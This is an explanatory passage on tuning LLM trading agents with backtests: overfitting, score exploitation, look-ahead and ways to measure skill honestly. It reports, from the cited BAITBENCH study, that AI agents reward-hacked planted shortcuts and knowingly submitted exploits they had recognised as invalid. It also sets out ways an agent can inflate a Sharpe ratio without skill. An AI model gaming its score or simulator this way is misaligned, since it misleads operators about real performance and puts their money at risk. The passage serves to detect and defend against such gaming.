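# Tuning LLM trading agents on backtests: overfitting to one period, exploiting the score, and how to check for both

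## What it means to tune a trading agent on a backtest

An LLM trading agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the type of system behind ChatGPT, makes trading decisions or writes the rules that make them. Developers want to know how well an agent trades before they give it money, so they run a backtest, which simulates how it would have performed on past market data. A backtest takes hours, while a live trial takes months, so developers can easily run many backtests with different prompts and keep the version that earned the most. Tuning here means using backtest scores to choose or change the agent.

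The version of an agent that scores highest after tuning may be skilled, or it may have been fitted to chance events in a single year, profited from a flaw in the simulator, or used information from the future. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what the agent does each day and how its score is used to change it.

### One simulated day

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes the usual design as a loop in which the agent takes in market information, stores experience, reasons, trades and adapts to the result. *EvolveTrade* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) runs such an agent in simulated trading of 15 large US stocks and cash.

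On the simulated date of 10 September 2025, the model receives a prompt with its instructions, the date and the portfolio it held the day before. It has tools to look up past prices, search the news and run Python. The simulator supplies prices up to that day's close and news up to the previous day. After using the tools, the model outputs the percentage of the portfolio to hold in each stock and in cash, adding up to 100. The simulator then buys and sells at the closing price to match those percentages, and revalues the portfolio at the next day's close.

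An agent with a fixed prompt put 6% of its money in JPMorgan that day and kept 6% in cash. Its portfolio rose 0.67% by the next close, or $669 on $100,000. A second agent used the same model with a prompt rewritten in earlier rounds of tuning. It put 19.54% in JPMorgan, kept 2% in cash and gained 1.18%, or $1,175. JPMorgan rose 1.67%, so the second agent's larger holding accounts for nearly half of the gap in returns.

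Other simulators accept orders instead of percentages. In *ATLAS* (Papadakis, Dimitriou and colleagues, 2025), the agent starts with $100,000 in cash and can send a market order (trade now at the best available price), a limit order (trade only at a stated price or better) or a stop order (trade once the price reaches a trigger). The simulator then determines which orders go through. Conventions like these affect how realistic a backtest is. For example, the EvolveTrade agent sees the closing price and also trades at it. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 papers, points out that a real trader normally can't do both.

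### From daily values to a score

Write $V_t$ for the value of the portfolio at the close of day $t$. The return on that day is

$$R_t = \frac{V_t - V_{t-1}}{V_{t-1}}$$

and the return over the whole backtest is the final value divided by the starting value, minus one. Return alone ignores how rough the ride was, so most papers also report the Sharpe ratio: the average return above the risk-free rate (what the money would have earned in, say, Treasury bills), divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Computed from daily figures and stated per year, it is

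$$\text{Sharpe ratio} = \sqrt{252}\times\frac{\bar{R} - r_f}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average daily return, $r_f$ the average daily risk-free rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the daily excess returns. The factor $\sqrt{252}$, about 15.9, annualises the ratio. A year has roughly 252 trading days, so the average return grows 252-fold over a year, while the standard deviation grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{252}$ if the days are independent. An agent that beats the risk-free rate by 0.15% a day, with a standard deviation of 1%, has a Sharpe ratio of about 2.4.

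Not all papers follow this convention. Papadakis and colleagues report daily ratios, so their best model's 0.146 on Eli Lilly shares is about 2.3 in annual terms. Kim and colleagues annualise but leave out the risk-free rate. Their tuned agent scored 8.43 in September 2025, but buying and holding the same 15 stocks scored 8.35. Prices rose steadily that month, and annualising scaled the month's results up to a ratio that almost nobody sustains for a year.

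Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from an earlier peak, as a share of that peak. A portfolio that drops from $120,000 to $90,000 has a maximum drawdown of 25%, even if it finishes the year at $130,000.

The tuning window is the period of data on which the developer compares versions of the agent and chooses among them. A holdout is data that the developer keeps out of that process and uses to test the chosen version. For example, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScientist-Quant*, let their search see scores from June 2021 to June 2023 and reserve June 2023 to May 2026 for one final test. Data labeled "out-of-sample" still belong to the tuning window if they help pick the winner, as in *EVOQUANT*, where Mao, Li and colleagues (2026) rank candidate strategies partly by their "out-of-sample" Sharpe ratio.

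Suppose an operator wants an agent to trade those 15 stocks. The operator writes ten prompts and combines each with five memory lengths and two position-size limits, which makes 100 settings. The operator runs the agent once with each setting over the same past year and keeps the setting with the highest annualised Sharpe ratio, 2.4. The year is the tuning window, each setting is one trial, and the operator has looked at no other data.

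### How the score gets back into the agent

In the oldest method, the operator changes only the agent's settings, reads the score for each setting at the end of the window, and picks one. Xu and colleagues say that the developers of FinMem, an early trading agent with a layered memory, chose its attitude to risk this way, taking the option with the highest return in the test period itself. Because a language model can trade differently each time it runs, the number of options depends on whether the operator compares averages or single runs. Xu and colleagues give the example of four prompts and three memory settings, with each combination run five times. Comparing averages means choosing among 12 configurations, while keeping the best single run means choosing among 60 runs. A single line in a prompt can also change the score a lot. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a rule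 asking for 30% cash in uncertain markets cut one model's maximum drawdown by 9.4 percentage points, though rules of this kind changed how much stock the agents held, not which stocks they picked.

ATLAS hands the rewriting to a language model. Its agent trades one stock and decides once a day. After every five decisions, the system converts the return over those five days into a score between 0 and 100:

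$$s = 50 + 250 \times \text{return}$$

with anything beyond the limits cut off. A gain of 2% scores 55 and a loss of 2% scores 45. A second call to the model then receives the earlier versions of the instructions with their scores, and proposes a new version for the next five days. It may edit the decision criteria and risk preferences, but the slots through which market data enter the prompt stay fixed. Papadakis and colleagues tried this on three stocks over two months in 2025, long enough for about eight rewrites. Average return beat that of a fixed prompt in 17 of the 21 pairings of model and stock, with three runs of each. That is a decent result on very little market history. On Eli Lilly, which fell 8.59%, one model went from a loss of 1.30% to a gain of 9.06%, while a simple moving-average rule with no language model gained 6.91%.

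EvolveTrade also rewrites the prompt every five trading days, but the rewriting model is given a fuller record: the allocations, the agent's stated reason for each holding, and the returns that followed. It can change both the agent's trading strategy and how the agent uses its tools. By 10 September the rewritten prompt contained an explicit formula for turning each stock's recent Sharpe ratio, momentum, volatility and drawdown into a portfolio weight. Over three months of 2025, the average Sharpe ratio was 3.67 with a rewrite every five days and 1.92 with a rewrite every day. Kim and colleagues suspect that daily rewriting fits the noise of single days. But in the rising market of April 2026, the five-day version held 40.1% cash on average and returned 3.69%, while a simpler agent with a fixed prompt and no tools returned 11.64%.

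Some systems leave the instructions unchanged and add written lessons for the model to read alongside them. In *An Adaptive Multi Agent Bitcoin Trading System* (2025), a language model compares each day's predictions with what the market did and writes feedback for the other agents, while a separate component adds weekly advice from fixed rules. *AQuA* (2026) does something similar for research by keeping a record of experimental results to guide later proposals. In these systems, the score influences the agent each time a lesson is written. The evidence that this improves trading is weak. Papadakis and colleagues tested weekly written reflection against their fixed prompts and found no systematic gain.

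A language model can also rewrite the strategy's program code. In EvoQuant, it diagnoses a weakness in an existing strategy and proposes edits. The system backtests them, rejects any that trade too rarely or lose too much from a peak, and replaces the current code only if the best remaining edit scores well enough. Mao and colleagues ran this on Chinese shares for 20 rounds on each pairing of four strategies with 30 stocks. That comes to 2,400 rounds, each of which can test several edits. *MadEvolve* (Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues, 2026) backtested 990 programs in a single run. Both systems use backtest scores to select programs, and they test candidates faster than a person choosing prompts could.

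Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The agent trades through the backtest window, the training program computes a reward from the profit, and an update makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. The cycle then repeats. Kim and colleagues cite FLAG-Trader and AlphaQuanter as trading systems of this type. Every update depends on the score, and because the updates change only weights, they leave no edited text or code for anyone to read.

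Unlike the rest, ATLAS and EvolveTrade move through the test period only once, so one week's result can affect only later weeks. This is an advantage, because a loop that replays the same year can fit the whole year. But a person can still adjust the settings after seeing results for the whole period and run the test again. Papadakis and colleagues describe their five-day window and scoring scale as "carefully selected for our evaluation period", which is tuning by hand on the period they report. An operator who chose five-day rewriting because of the EvolveTrade comparison, and then quoted the Sharpe ratio for those same three months, would be doing the same thing.

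### Three ways for a good score to mislead

Suppose the operator's winning setting sells any stock that has fallen two days in a row, and the runner-up waits for three. In the tuning year, the two-day rule happened to sell one stock the day before it dropped 15%. The data were correct and the simulator was fair, but nothing suggests that the luck will repeat. This is an example of backtest overfitting, which means choosing a version because it fits chance events in the tuning period, so that its advantage shrinks or disappears in other periods.

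Suppose the simulator charges nothing for trading. One setting replaces the whole 100,000-dollar portfolio every day and makes 50 dollars a day before costs. In a real market, commissions and the gap between buying and selling prices would cost it 100 dollars a day. The backtest shows a gain of about 12,600 dollars over the year, but a real account would have lost about as much. This is score exploitation, which means raising the measured score through a flaw in the scoring rule or simulator, without trading better. AI researchers usually call it reward hacking, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines as improving a measured objective through omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome. It doesn't require intent, since picking the best-scoring of 100 settings is enough to select one that profits from the missing fee. Agents that write code can also exploit a flaw knowingly.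 *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and counted 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents as reward hacking. The agents often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid. Because the shortcuts were planted, the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in trading, but it is a reason not to give a code-writing agent access to its own scoring program.

The third fault is look-ahead, which means using information that was not available at the simulated time of the decision. For example, a news search set to 10 March might return an article dated 10 March that the publisher updated on the 12th, after the share price had moved. Bugs in the scoring code can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues found that code reused from earlier projects computed some measures over the full span of data, so the tuning search received feedback from the period meant for the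 final test.

A language model can also pick up knowledge of the test period during training, which is called model memory. For example, Nvidia fell 17.0% on the first trading day after 24 January 2025. A model whose training text runs to the end of 2025 was probably trained on reports of that fall. If it holds little Nvidia on the simulated 24 January, we can't tell whether it assessed the risk or recalled the outcome. Checking the dates on news articles doesn't address this problem, but Kim and colleagues reduced it by testing each model on months after its knowledge cutoff.

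A check for one of these faults can miss the others. If the operator runs the winning setting on a second year, an advantage that came from luck should mostly disappear. But a backtest that charges no trading fees will produce the same false profit again, and model memory remains a problem if the second year also falls before the model's training cutoff. Realistic fees and perfect timestamps don't correct for choosing the best of 100 settings. Neither does running the winner five more times, which only measures how much the model's output varies. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) therefore treats look-ahead and search as separate problems with separate remedies. None of the 18 papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed fully addressed any of information timing, model memory or the selection of configurations.

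All three faults could have contributed to the operator's 2.4 at once. This is more likely because the operator took the best of 100 settings instead of picking one at random. A missing fee or a leaked headline pushes the settings that benefit from it up the ranking, and luck alone would give the best of 100 unskilled settings a respectable score.

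## Choose a score that cannot be raised without skill

Even in a flawless simulator, every common trading score can rise without better trading. Holding more stock raises profit in a year when the market rises. Taking on the risk of rare, large losses raises the Sharpe ratio if none of those losses occurs during the tuning window. An operator who knows these flaws in a score can correct for them before tuning starts, when they don't yet have a favourite setting that could bias the correction.

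### Profit rewards market exposure

An agent that keeps all its money in stocks during a good year will make money almost whatever it picks. To separate this market exposure from the agent's choices, an evaluator regresses the agent's daily returns on the market's:

$$R_t - r_f = \alpha + \beta\,(M_t - r_f) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $M_t$ is the market's return on day $t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. Beta ($\beta$) measures market exposure. An agent with a beta of 0.9 tends to gain 0.9% when the market gains 1%. Alpha ($\alpha$) is the average return that market exposure doesn't explain.

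Suppose the market beats the risk-free rate by 20 percentage points in the tuning year. A bold agent with a beta of 0.9 beats the risk-free rate by 21 points, and a cautious agent with a beta of 0.5 beats it by 14. The bold agent earns more profit, but the cautious agent has the higher alpha, 4 points against 3, because market exposure explains 18 of the bold agent's 21 points and 10 of the cautious agent's 14.

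Jackson Wang's *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* uses a regression to measure how much of LLM agents' returns came from exposure to four factors: the market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners. The last three are included because leaning toward growth stocks in a good year for growth takes no more skill than holding the market. Six models traded 56 large US stocks through the crash and rebound of 2020, the bear market of 2022 and the rally of 2026. Each agent started with $100,000, could hold up to ten stocks, and made decisions after every fifth market close.

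None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. In the median run, the four exposures accounted for 78% of the return, measured by summing the absolute values of its components. A single run is weak evidence because its alpha has a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year, so an agent would need an alpha of roughly 14% a year for the result to be statistically significant. The average over all the runs is better evidence, and it suggests that agents that read only public prices and headlines have little stock-picking skill. Wang notes that KTD-Fin, a benchmark on Chinese stocks, also attributed most of what LLM agents earn to market and style exposure.

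The 2022 results show why profit is a misleading score. An S&P 500 fund lost 18.6% that year, and all six models lost less on average. This was because they kept only 44% of their money in stocks on an average day.

Wang tested prompt rules one at a time, as a tuning loop does, though he didn't tune the agents. In one test, GPT-5.6 Luna traded nine stocks and index funds with an added instruction to keep half its money in cash. The instruction raised the 2022 return by 24.3 points and cut the 2020 return by 24.8 points. An operator's decision to keep the rule would therefore have depended on which of those years they tuned on, and they would have learned nothing about the agent's ability to choose stocks.

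Market exposure is harder to see in options. A call option gives its holder the right to buy the underlying asset at a fixed price (the strike), so it gains value when the asset's price rises. A put option gives the right to sell at the strike, so it gains value when the price falls. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a research loop in which a language model can propose trading rules, but fixed code decides whether they pass. The code tests the rules first on a discovery period and then on a later validation period.

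One candidate bought call spreads on the S&P 500 and held them overnight. In a call spread, the trader buys one call and sells another with a higher strike, which caps both the cost and the possible gain. The candidate passed every validation test, with a weekly Sharpe ratio of 2.27. Zhang regressed the profit of each trade on the index's own move over the same hours, and that move accounted for 56% of the validation payoff. To test whether the rest could be luck, Zhang used a bootstrap, which redraws the weeks at random many times and recomputes the average each time. The low end of the range was below zero, so the loop rejected the candidate.

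Testing the opposite of a rule is an even easier check. In another campaign, Zhang tried 232 simple rules on eight exchange-traded funds, and four passed discovery. All four used the same signal, but some bought after a 20-day fall and others after a 20-day rise. If buying on a condition and buying on its opposite both make money, the condition carries no information, and the profit came from owning the funds while they rose. Three of the four went on to validation and failed every performance test.

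### The Sharpe ratio rewards losses that haven't happened yet

Consider a policy that normally earns 1% a month above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 0.5%. Each month it also has a 1-in-36 chance of losing 40%. Its expected monthly return is

$$\tfrac{35}{36}\times 1\% - \tfrac{1}{36}\times 40\% \approx -0.14\%$$

so anyone who runs it for long enough should expect to lose money. But the probability that a 12-month window contains no loss is $(35/36)^{12}$, or about 71%. In such a window the annualised Sharpe ratio is about

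$$\sqrt{12}\times\frac{1\%}{0.5\%} \approx 6.9$$

With the true odds, the ratio is −0.07. If one of the operator's 100 settings behaved like this, it would beat the winning score of 2.4 in about seven out of ten tuning years. Longer windows help slowly, since the loss is still absent from 36% of three-year windows and 18% of five-year windows.

A ratio of 7 is strange even compared with what perfect foresight would have earned. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) considers analysts who knew, every year from 1981 to 1999, which half of the companies in each industry would do better. A fund that bought those halves, bet against the others and spread its capital evenly over the industries would have had a Sharpe ratio of 4.26. It could never have had a losing year, but its ratio stayed in single digits because some years were much better than others, and the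 standard deviation counts an unusually good year as risk.

This suggests a way to raise the ratio without forecasting anything, which is to sell off the best outcomes. A trader who owns an index fund and sells a call on it receives a fee now and gives up any gain above the strike. Selling a put also brings in a fee, in exchange for covering someone else's losses below the strike. Both trades make ordinary months look better. For an index with normally distributed returns and a Sharpe ratio of $S$, Goetzmann and colleagues show that the highest ratio available from options on that index is

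$$S^* = \sqrt{e^{S^2}-1}$$

An investor with no skill can turn an index with a Sharpe ratio of 1.00 into a portfolio with a ratio of 1.31. In a more realistic example, where the index can't fall below zero, the index has a ratio of 0.631. The investor can raise this to 0.743 by selling 0.77 calls with a strike 12% above the starting price and 2.58 puts with a strike 12% below it for each unit of the index held. If the index falls 30% over the year, this portfolio loses about 75%.

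These gains are modest because they are averages over all outcomes, including crashes. In a short window without a crash, the gain can be far larger, as in the 40% example. Goetzmann and colleagues mention a Dallas hedge fund that claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry in 1998. The ratio appears to have come partly from selling puts that would lose money only if stocks fell a long way. The Art Institute of Chicago, one of the fund's investors, lost nearly $43 million.

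Most LLM agents trade only stocks, but banning options doesn't remove the problem, because a trader can imitate an option by changing the size of a position as the price moves. If a prompt tells an agent to take small profits quickly and buy more of whatever has fallen, the agent limits its gains but not its losses, much like a trader who sells calls and puts.

An agent can also raise its ratio by changing its exposure partway through the test. Suppose its average excess return so far is $\bar{x}_h$, its Sharpe ratio so far is $S_h$, and the best ratio it can expect from here on is $S^*$. Goetzmann and colleagues find that the ratio for the whole period is highest if the agent now aims for an average excess return of

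$$\bar{x}_f = \bar{x}_h\,\frac{1+1/S_h^2}{1+1/S^{*2}}$$

If the standard deviation so far is 15% and $S^*$ is 0.6, an agent that has averaged 14% should aim for only 8% from now on, which protects its lucky start. An agent that has averaged 2% should aim for about 30%, which requires heavy borrowing. If the average so far is negative, the formula no longer applies and the best response is to borrow as much as possible. None of these changes reflects a new view of the market. An agent whose prompt includes its return since the start, as in Wang's benchmark, has the main information it would need to behave this way.

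Smoothing valuations also raises the Sharpe ratio. *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) describes fund managers who spread a loss over several months by choosing generous prices for assets that rarely trade. Suppose six monthly excess returns are 2%, 2%, −4%, 2%, 2% and 2%. Reporting the third, fourth and fifth months as zero leaves the average at 1% but raises the annualised ratio from 1.4 to 3.2. A backtest can smooth returns by accident if the simulator keeps using the last traded price of an asset that nobody is trading.

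It is unclear how far tuned LLM agents exploit any of this. The argument above comes from theory and from funds run by people, and there is still no documented case of a tuned LLM agent gaming its Sharpe ratio. The closest is a rule that the language model in Zhang's loop proposed on its thirteenth run. The rule sold put spreads on a Nasdaq fund on Mondays and Tuesdays. It had Sharpe ratios near 3 in discovery and validation, then failed its final test. But the model could choose between only two option structures, and the loop didn't select on the Sharpe ratio, so this case doesn't show that a Sharpe target pushes models toward hidden risk.

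*Trade-R1* (2026) argues that training on realised profit can teach a model to exploit volatility. In *BAITBENCH*, where the shortcuts were unrelated to trading, prompts stressing validity lowered the rate of reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points.

### A measure that trading tricks can't raise

Writing with Goetzmann and Spiegel, Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, showed that traders can game the popular measures even when trading is expensive. They then worked out which measure a trader can't game. The main requirement is that a trader with no information can't expect to raise the score by departing from the benchmark, while a trader with real information can. As Rácz gives it, the formula is

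$$\hat\Theta = \frac{1}{(1-\rho)\,\Delta t}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{1+r_t}{1+r_{f,t}}\right]^{1-\rho}\right)$$

There are $T$ returns, each covering a period of $\Delta t$ years (1/12 for monthly data). In period $t$ the portfolio returns $r_t$ and the risk-free asset returns $r_{f,t}$. The number $\rho$ sets how heavily losses count and can't equal 1. The score is expressed as an annual return, so a portfolio that scores 5% is rated equal to a riskless asset paying 5% above the risk-free rate.

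A higher return in any month raises this score, so an agent can't improve it by giving up its best months to look steadier. Large losses lower the score disproportionately. Each month is scored separately and then added to the total, so the agent has no incentive to borrow after a bad start or take less risk after a good one.

Both Rácz and the original article use values of $\rho$ between 2 and 4. The operator can also calculate $\rho$ from the benchmark by dividing its average return above the risk-free rate by the variance of its log returns. A market that beats the risk-free rate by 6% a year with a volatility of 16% gives about 2.3. The operator should fix $\rho$ before tuning so that it can't be chosen based on the results.

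With $\rho = 3$, the policy with the hidden 40% loss scores as follows.

| What the window contains | Average monthly excess return | Annualised Sharpe ratio | Manipulation-proof measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, no loss | 1.00% | 6.9 | +12% |
| 12 months, one loss | −2.42% | −0.7 | −73% |
| The true odds | −0.14% | −0.07 | −18% |

The measure can't count a loss that isn't in the sample, so in the crash-free year it gives 12% to a policy whose true score is −18%. But it is harder to fool than the Sharpe ratio, which is 7 for the same policy in the same year. An agent with no hidden loss that earned 15% above the risk-free rate with a volatility of 10% would have a Sharpe ratio of only 1.5, but it would score about 13% on this measure and rank above the policy with the hidden loss.

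Smoothing can also raise the score slightly, although Rácz writes that it can't improve the measure. In the six-month example above, the score rises from 11.0% to 11.8%, while the Sharpe ratio more than doubles.

Rácz also describes a warning sign called the doubt ratio, which Brown and colleagues built from the same measure. It is approximately

$$\text{doubt ratio} \approx \frac{2\bar{x}}{s^2}+1$$

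where $\bar{x}$ is the average excess return and $s^2$ its variance. A very high value means that only an extremely cautious investor would turn the fund down, which is suspicious. Brown and colleagues flagged 34 of 1,710 hedge funds with ratios above 150, and five other statistical checks also raised doubts about 80% of those. The crash-free year of the 40% policy gives a doubt ratio of 801. The operator's winning setting, with an average of 0.15% a day and a standard deviation of 1%, gives 31. So this check would catch the extreme case, though it says nothing about whether the 2.4 came from luck.

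Another approach is to assume the worst about losses missing from the sample. *A strategy-proof test of portfolio returns* proposes a significance test that corrects for tail losses that haven't occurred yet, without assuming a particular shape for the returns. Such a test can be demanding. On average, a policy without skill ends with no more money than the risk-free asset would have produced, so its chance of finishing with at least 20 times that amount is at most 1 in 20, whatever losses are missing from the sample. Likewise, a policy without skill could match the 12.7% gain of the crash-free year up to 89% of the time. An operator who can't wait for more data has to add the missing loss, either by including a crash such as 2020 in the test or by calculating what the agent's positions would lose if prices fell 30% overnight.

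### A real case with a 95% win rate

Zhang tested a trade that closely resembles the 40% example. At 10:00 each morning, it sold a put on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, with a strike 5 dollars below the current price. It also bought a put with a strike 5 dollars below that, to limit losses. Both puts expired the same day. The trade kept its fee unless SPY dropped by more than 5 dollars.

The trade won on 95.2% of days. In the discovery period, its average profit after costs was 0.56% of the 5-dollar gap between the strikes, and in validation it was 0.72%, or about 3 dollars a day on a standard contract of 100 shares. It could lose up to nearly 500 dollars in a day, which would cancel roughly 150 days of average profit. The trade still passed every test in both periods.

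Zhang then found that the market's own movement explained between 13% and 30% of the profit. The remainder was positive on average, but the low end of its bootstrap range was slightly below zero in both periods. A rule written beforehand required the low end to be above zero, so the trade failed. The best of five further versions, with a strike only 2 dollars below the price, failed one of eight conditions, and the same trade on a Nasdaq fund failed the same one. The trade's worst weeks on both funds came during the same market shocks, in April 2024, August and September 2024, and March and April 2025.

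Skipping the day after any move of 1% or more, to avoid such shocks, made the results worse. The large losses came on the first day of a shock, which usually followed a calm day. By the next day the fees had gone up, and selling puts paid best. Zhang concludes that the profit is real, and that it is payment for absorbing shocks that nobody can predict from the previous day's prices. The bootstrap could reveal this only because the data contained several shocks, and the same trade would probably have passed if tested over a calm half-year.

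### Comparing the remedies

The simplest correction is to subtract the market's return from the agent's. *Trading-R1* (2025) builds this into training. Its model rates a stock from strong sell to strong buy, and the reward depends on how the stock then performs relative to the market, with an extra penalty for calls in the wrong direction. But subtracting the market's return assumes every position has a beta of 1. If the market rises 20%, an agent that buys stocks with a beta of 1.5 beats it by about 10 percentage points without choosing well, and if the market falls, an agent can beat it by holding cash.

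Restricting an agent to a list of companies that are large today also gives it a large advantage that doesn't come from skill. Wang's 56 stocks are all such companies, which is why holding them in equal amounts returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for the S&P 500 fund.

Using alpha instead of a plain difference corrects for beta, but selling options also raises alpha. In the example where the index has a Sharpe ratio of 0.631, the portfolio that maximises the ratio has an alpha of about 3.2% a year at the same expected return as the index, based on the formulas in Goetzmann and colleagues. Borrowing to enlarge the position raises alpha further.

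Comparing the agent with random portfolios is a more direct test of whether it chose well. For every purchase and sale, Wang swapped the stock for a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent without skill should average the 50th percentile, and the runs averaged the 54th. Seven of the 91 runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, slightly more than expected by chance at either end. Swapping whole portfolios within sectors put the agents at the 48th percentile.

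This comparison keeps the day and the sector fixed, so good timing and sector choice don't raise the score. An agent can still raise it by picking the riskiest stocks in each sector during a rising market. The comparison also misses hidden losses, because the random portfolios cover the same calm window as the agent.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Policy-Value Audit*, apply a similar idea to decisions about company earnings. They compared an LLM agent with a fixed rule on 723 earnings announcements by 44 US consumer companies. Before each announcement, the agent and the rule each bet on a rise (coded as 1), bet on a fall (−1) or stay out (0). The value of using the agent instead of the rule is

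$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_e (a_e^{\text{agent}} - a_e^{\text{rule}})\,r_e$$

where $N$ is the number of announcements, $a_e$ is the bet on announcement $e$, and $r_e$ is the stock's return over the surrounding three days, adjusted for market factors. The result was +15.2 basis points per announcement. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

Most evaluations would stop there. But the agent departed from the rule 310 times, and in 294 of those cases it bought a stock that the rule had left alone. Those stocks rose 67.4 basis points on average, so buying 294 of them at random would have made money too. The audit therefore keeps the number and type of changes fixed and spreads them at random over the announcements where the agent could have made them. Eight changes were bets on a fall, which would lose 67.4 on average, and the other eight were mixed, with an average of −79.4. Random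 placement would have earned

$$C = \frac{294\times 67.4 - 8\times 67.4 - 8\times 79.4}{723} \approx 25.8$$

basis points per announcement. The agent's choice of announcements was therefore worth 15.2 − 25.8 = −10.6. This is well within what chance would produce, so the agent may have no skill at choosing, or a little. The study could reliably detect only a large skill, of about 142 basis points per changed decision.

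Chen and colleagues also ran the audit on simulated agents that had no skill. Testing $V$ against zero wrongly classified 11.6% of them as skilled, while the audit misclassified 5.3%, close to the intended 5%. More data makes the test against zero worse, because a positive $V$ becomes easier to distinguish from zero even when the agent has no skill. In one set of simulations, the test's error rate reached 88%.

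The audit gives no credit for skill at deciding how often to buy, which it counts as part of the random benchmark, and it ignores the size of each bet. It also assumes that an agent without skill would be equally likely to make its changes at any eligible announcement. The audit can also mistake leaked information for skill. When simulated agents could see part of the return they were betting on, it classified 64.8% of them as skilled, until Chen and colleagues scored only the returns that came after the decision. Tuning on the audit's result would therefore reward any such leak.

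The remaining option is to use a set of pass/fail gates instead of relying on one number. In Zhang's loop, a rule must pass every gate. It must make money after costs, including when costs are higher, and the low end of its bootstrap range must be above zero. In the reference campaign on SPY, it also needs at least 120 trades in discovery and no losing year in validation. A score only ranks the rules that have passed, by their weakest result, so a high average can't make up for a bad year.

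The minimum number of trades matters because some agents hardly trade. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, found that one model made no trades in 358 of 360 simulated runs. Such an agent has almost no drawdown and pays almost nothing in trading costs, so a score based on either would rank it highly. Xue recommends reporting how much an agent trades alongside its score. The same applies to agents that mostly hold cash. In Wang's tests, the instruction to keep half the money in cash cut the maximum drawdown by 18.4 points.

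Gates catch only the faults that someone anticipated. The overnight call spread passed all its original gates even though more than half its profit came from market movement, and Zhang added a gate for that afterwards. In a campaign on hourly bitcoin bets, only one of 138 rules passed, and it turned out to use trading volume from the same period it was predicting.

The operator could sensibly require a minimum level of trading and a positive alpha from each of the 100 settings, then rank those that pass by the manipulation-proof measure. This still depends on whether the simulator charges realistic prices. The most promising version of Zhang's put trade would pass every test if entering it cost 0.5% of the gap between the strikes or a little less, but would clearly fail at 1%.

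## Secure the trading simulator before tuning begins

An error in a trading simulator can go unnoticed for years if it affects only unusual trades. Suppose a simulator lets an agent sell any number of shares at the last recorded price, even in a small company whose shares trade only twice a day. Someone who tests a few ordinary strategies on large companies will never profit from this error. But if 2% of possible settings trade small companies heavily, a search over 100 independently chosen settings has an 87% chance of including at least one. A search over 990 programs, as in MadEvolve, is almost certain to include one.

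The search keeps a setting that exploits a simulator error, because doing so often raises the score more than trading skill does. If the loop rewrites prompts or code, later versions start from the highest-scoring one and can exploit the error more heavily.

### Errors of timing

In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much different backtesting errors change the results. They tested six forecasting methods, none of them a language model, on large US and Chinese stocks from 2016 to 2024. In the correct version, each method ranks the stocks after the market closes, and the simulator buys the top tenth at the next day's open. The best Sharpe ratio in this version was 0.93. They then introduced one error at a time, leaving everything else unchanged.

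| Error | Change in the Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Using the whole day's data but buying at that day's open | +4.3 to +26.2 |
| Using averages that reach three days into the future | 0 to +21.8 |
| Buying at the same close that produced the signal | −0.3 to +0.5 |
| Rescaling the data with averages from the full period | −0.1 to +0.4 |
| Using future returns to decide which stocks are related | −0.2 to +0.4 |

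The error that raises the score most is easy to make because daily price data usually come as one row per day, with the open, high, low, close and volume. If the simulator computes the signal from the whole row and fills the order at that day's open, the agent can buy a stock at $100 after seeing it close at $106. Even a simple rule that ranks stocks by their past 20-day return gained more than 5 points of Sharpe ratio this way. Settings without the error can't match that gain, so a search will pick a setting with the error if one is available.

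Buying at the same close that produced the signal, as EvolveTrade does, made almost no difference. This suggests the convention is fairly safe for signals built from daily prices, but it can badly distort backtest results when the signal comes from news.

Many backtests match each headline to the price row with the same date. If a company reports strong earnings at 16:05, the backtest treats the report as known at the 16:00 close, so the agent can buy at a price that doesn't yet reflect it. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* measures the effect with a simple rule on 2026 data. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline about an earnings beat or a raised outlook, and bets against it after a miss or a cut. It earned 32.0 basis points a trade when headlines were matched by calendar date and trades ran from close to close, but lost 6.7 when headlines were shown at their publication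 time and trades started at the next open. The difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the close. Trades on those headlines earned an average of 103.0 basis points by the first method and lost 8.3 by the second.

The comparison changes both the timestamp and the fill price, and the error occurs only when both change. In another experiment, Wang showed LLM agents the evening's headlines early but still filled their orders at the next open. Their decisions were no better than those of agents with correct timestamps. Even measured from the earlier close, their trades in the affected stocks gained only 0.53% over five days, which isn't statistically significant. So these untuned agents benefited little from the early news. A search over prompts would probably increase the benefit, because it would favour whichever prompt relied most on evening headlines.

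When a timestamp is doubtful, it is safer to show the item late. Wang's benchmark treats an item with a date but no time as if it came out at the end of that day. Company accounts need the same care because companies restate them, and so does an agent's memory because it may hold lessons that the agent wrote after the simulated date.

A feature can also include part of the outcome it is supposed to predict. The bitcoin rule from *Hard to Fool* had this flaw. It placed hourly bets on Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on future events, using the hour's trading volume. Nobody knows that volume until the hour is over, and it often jumps when the price does. Zhang now labels such rules descriptive and doesn't count them as evidence.

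### Costs and missing companies

A simulator that fills every order at the last traded price ignores the spread, which is the gap between buying and selling prices. It also ignores market impact, which is the way a large order pushes the price against the trader. Wang's benchmark charges each trade

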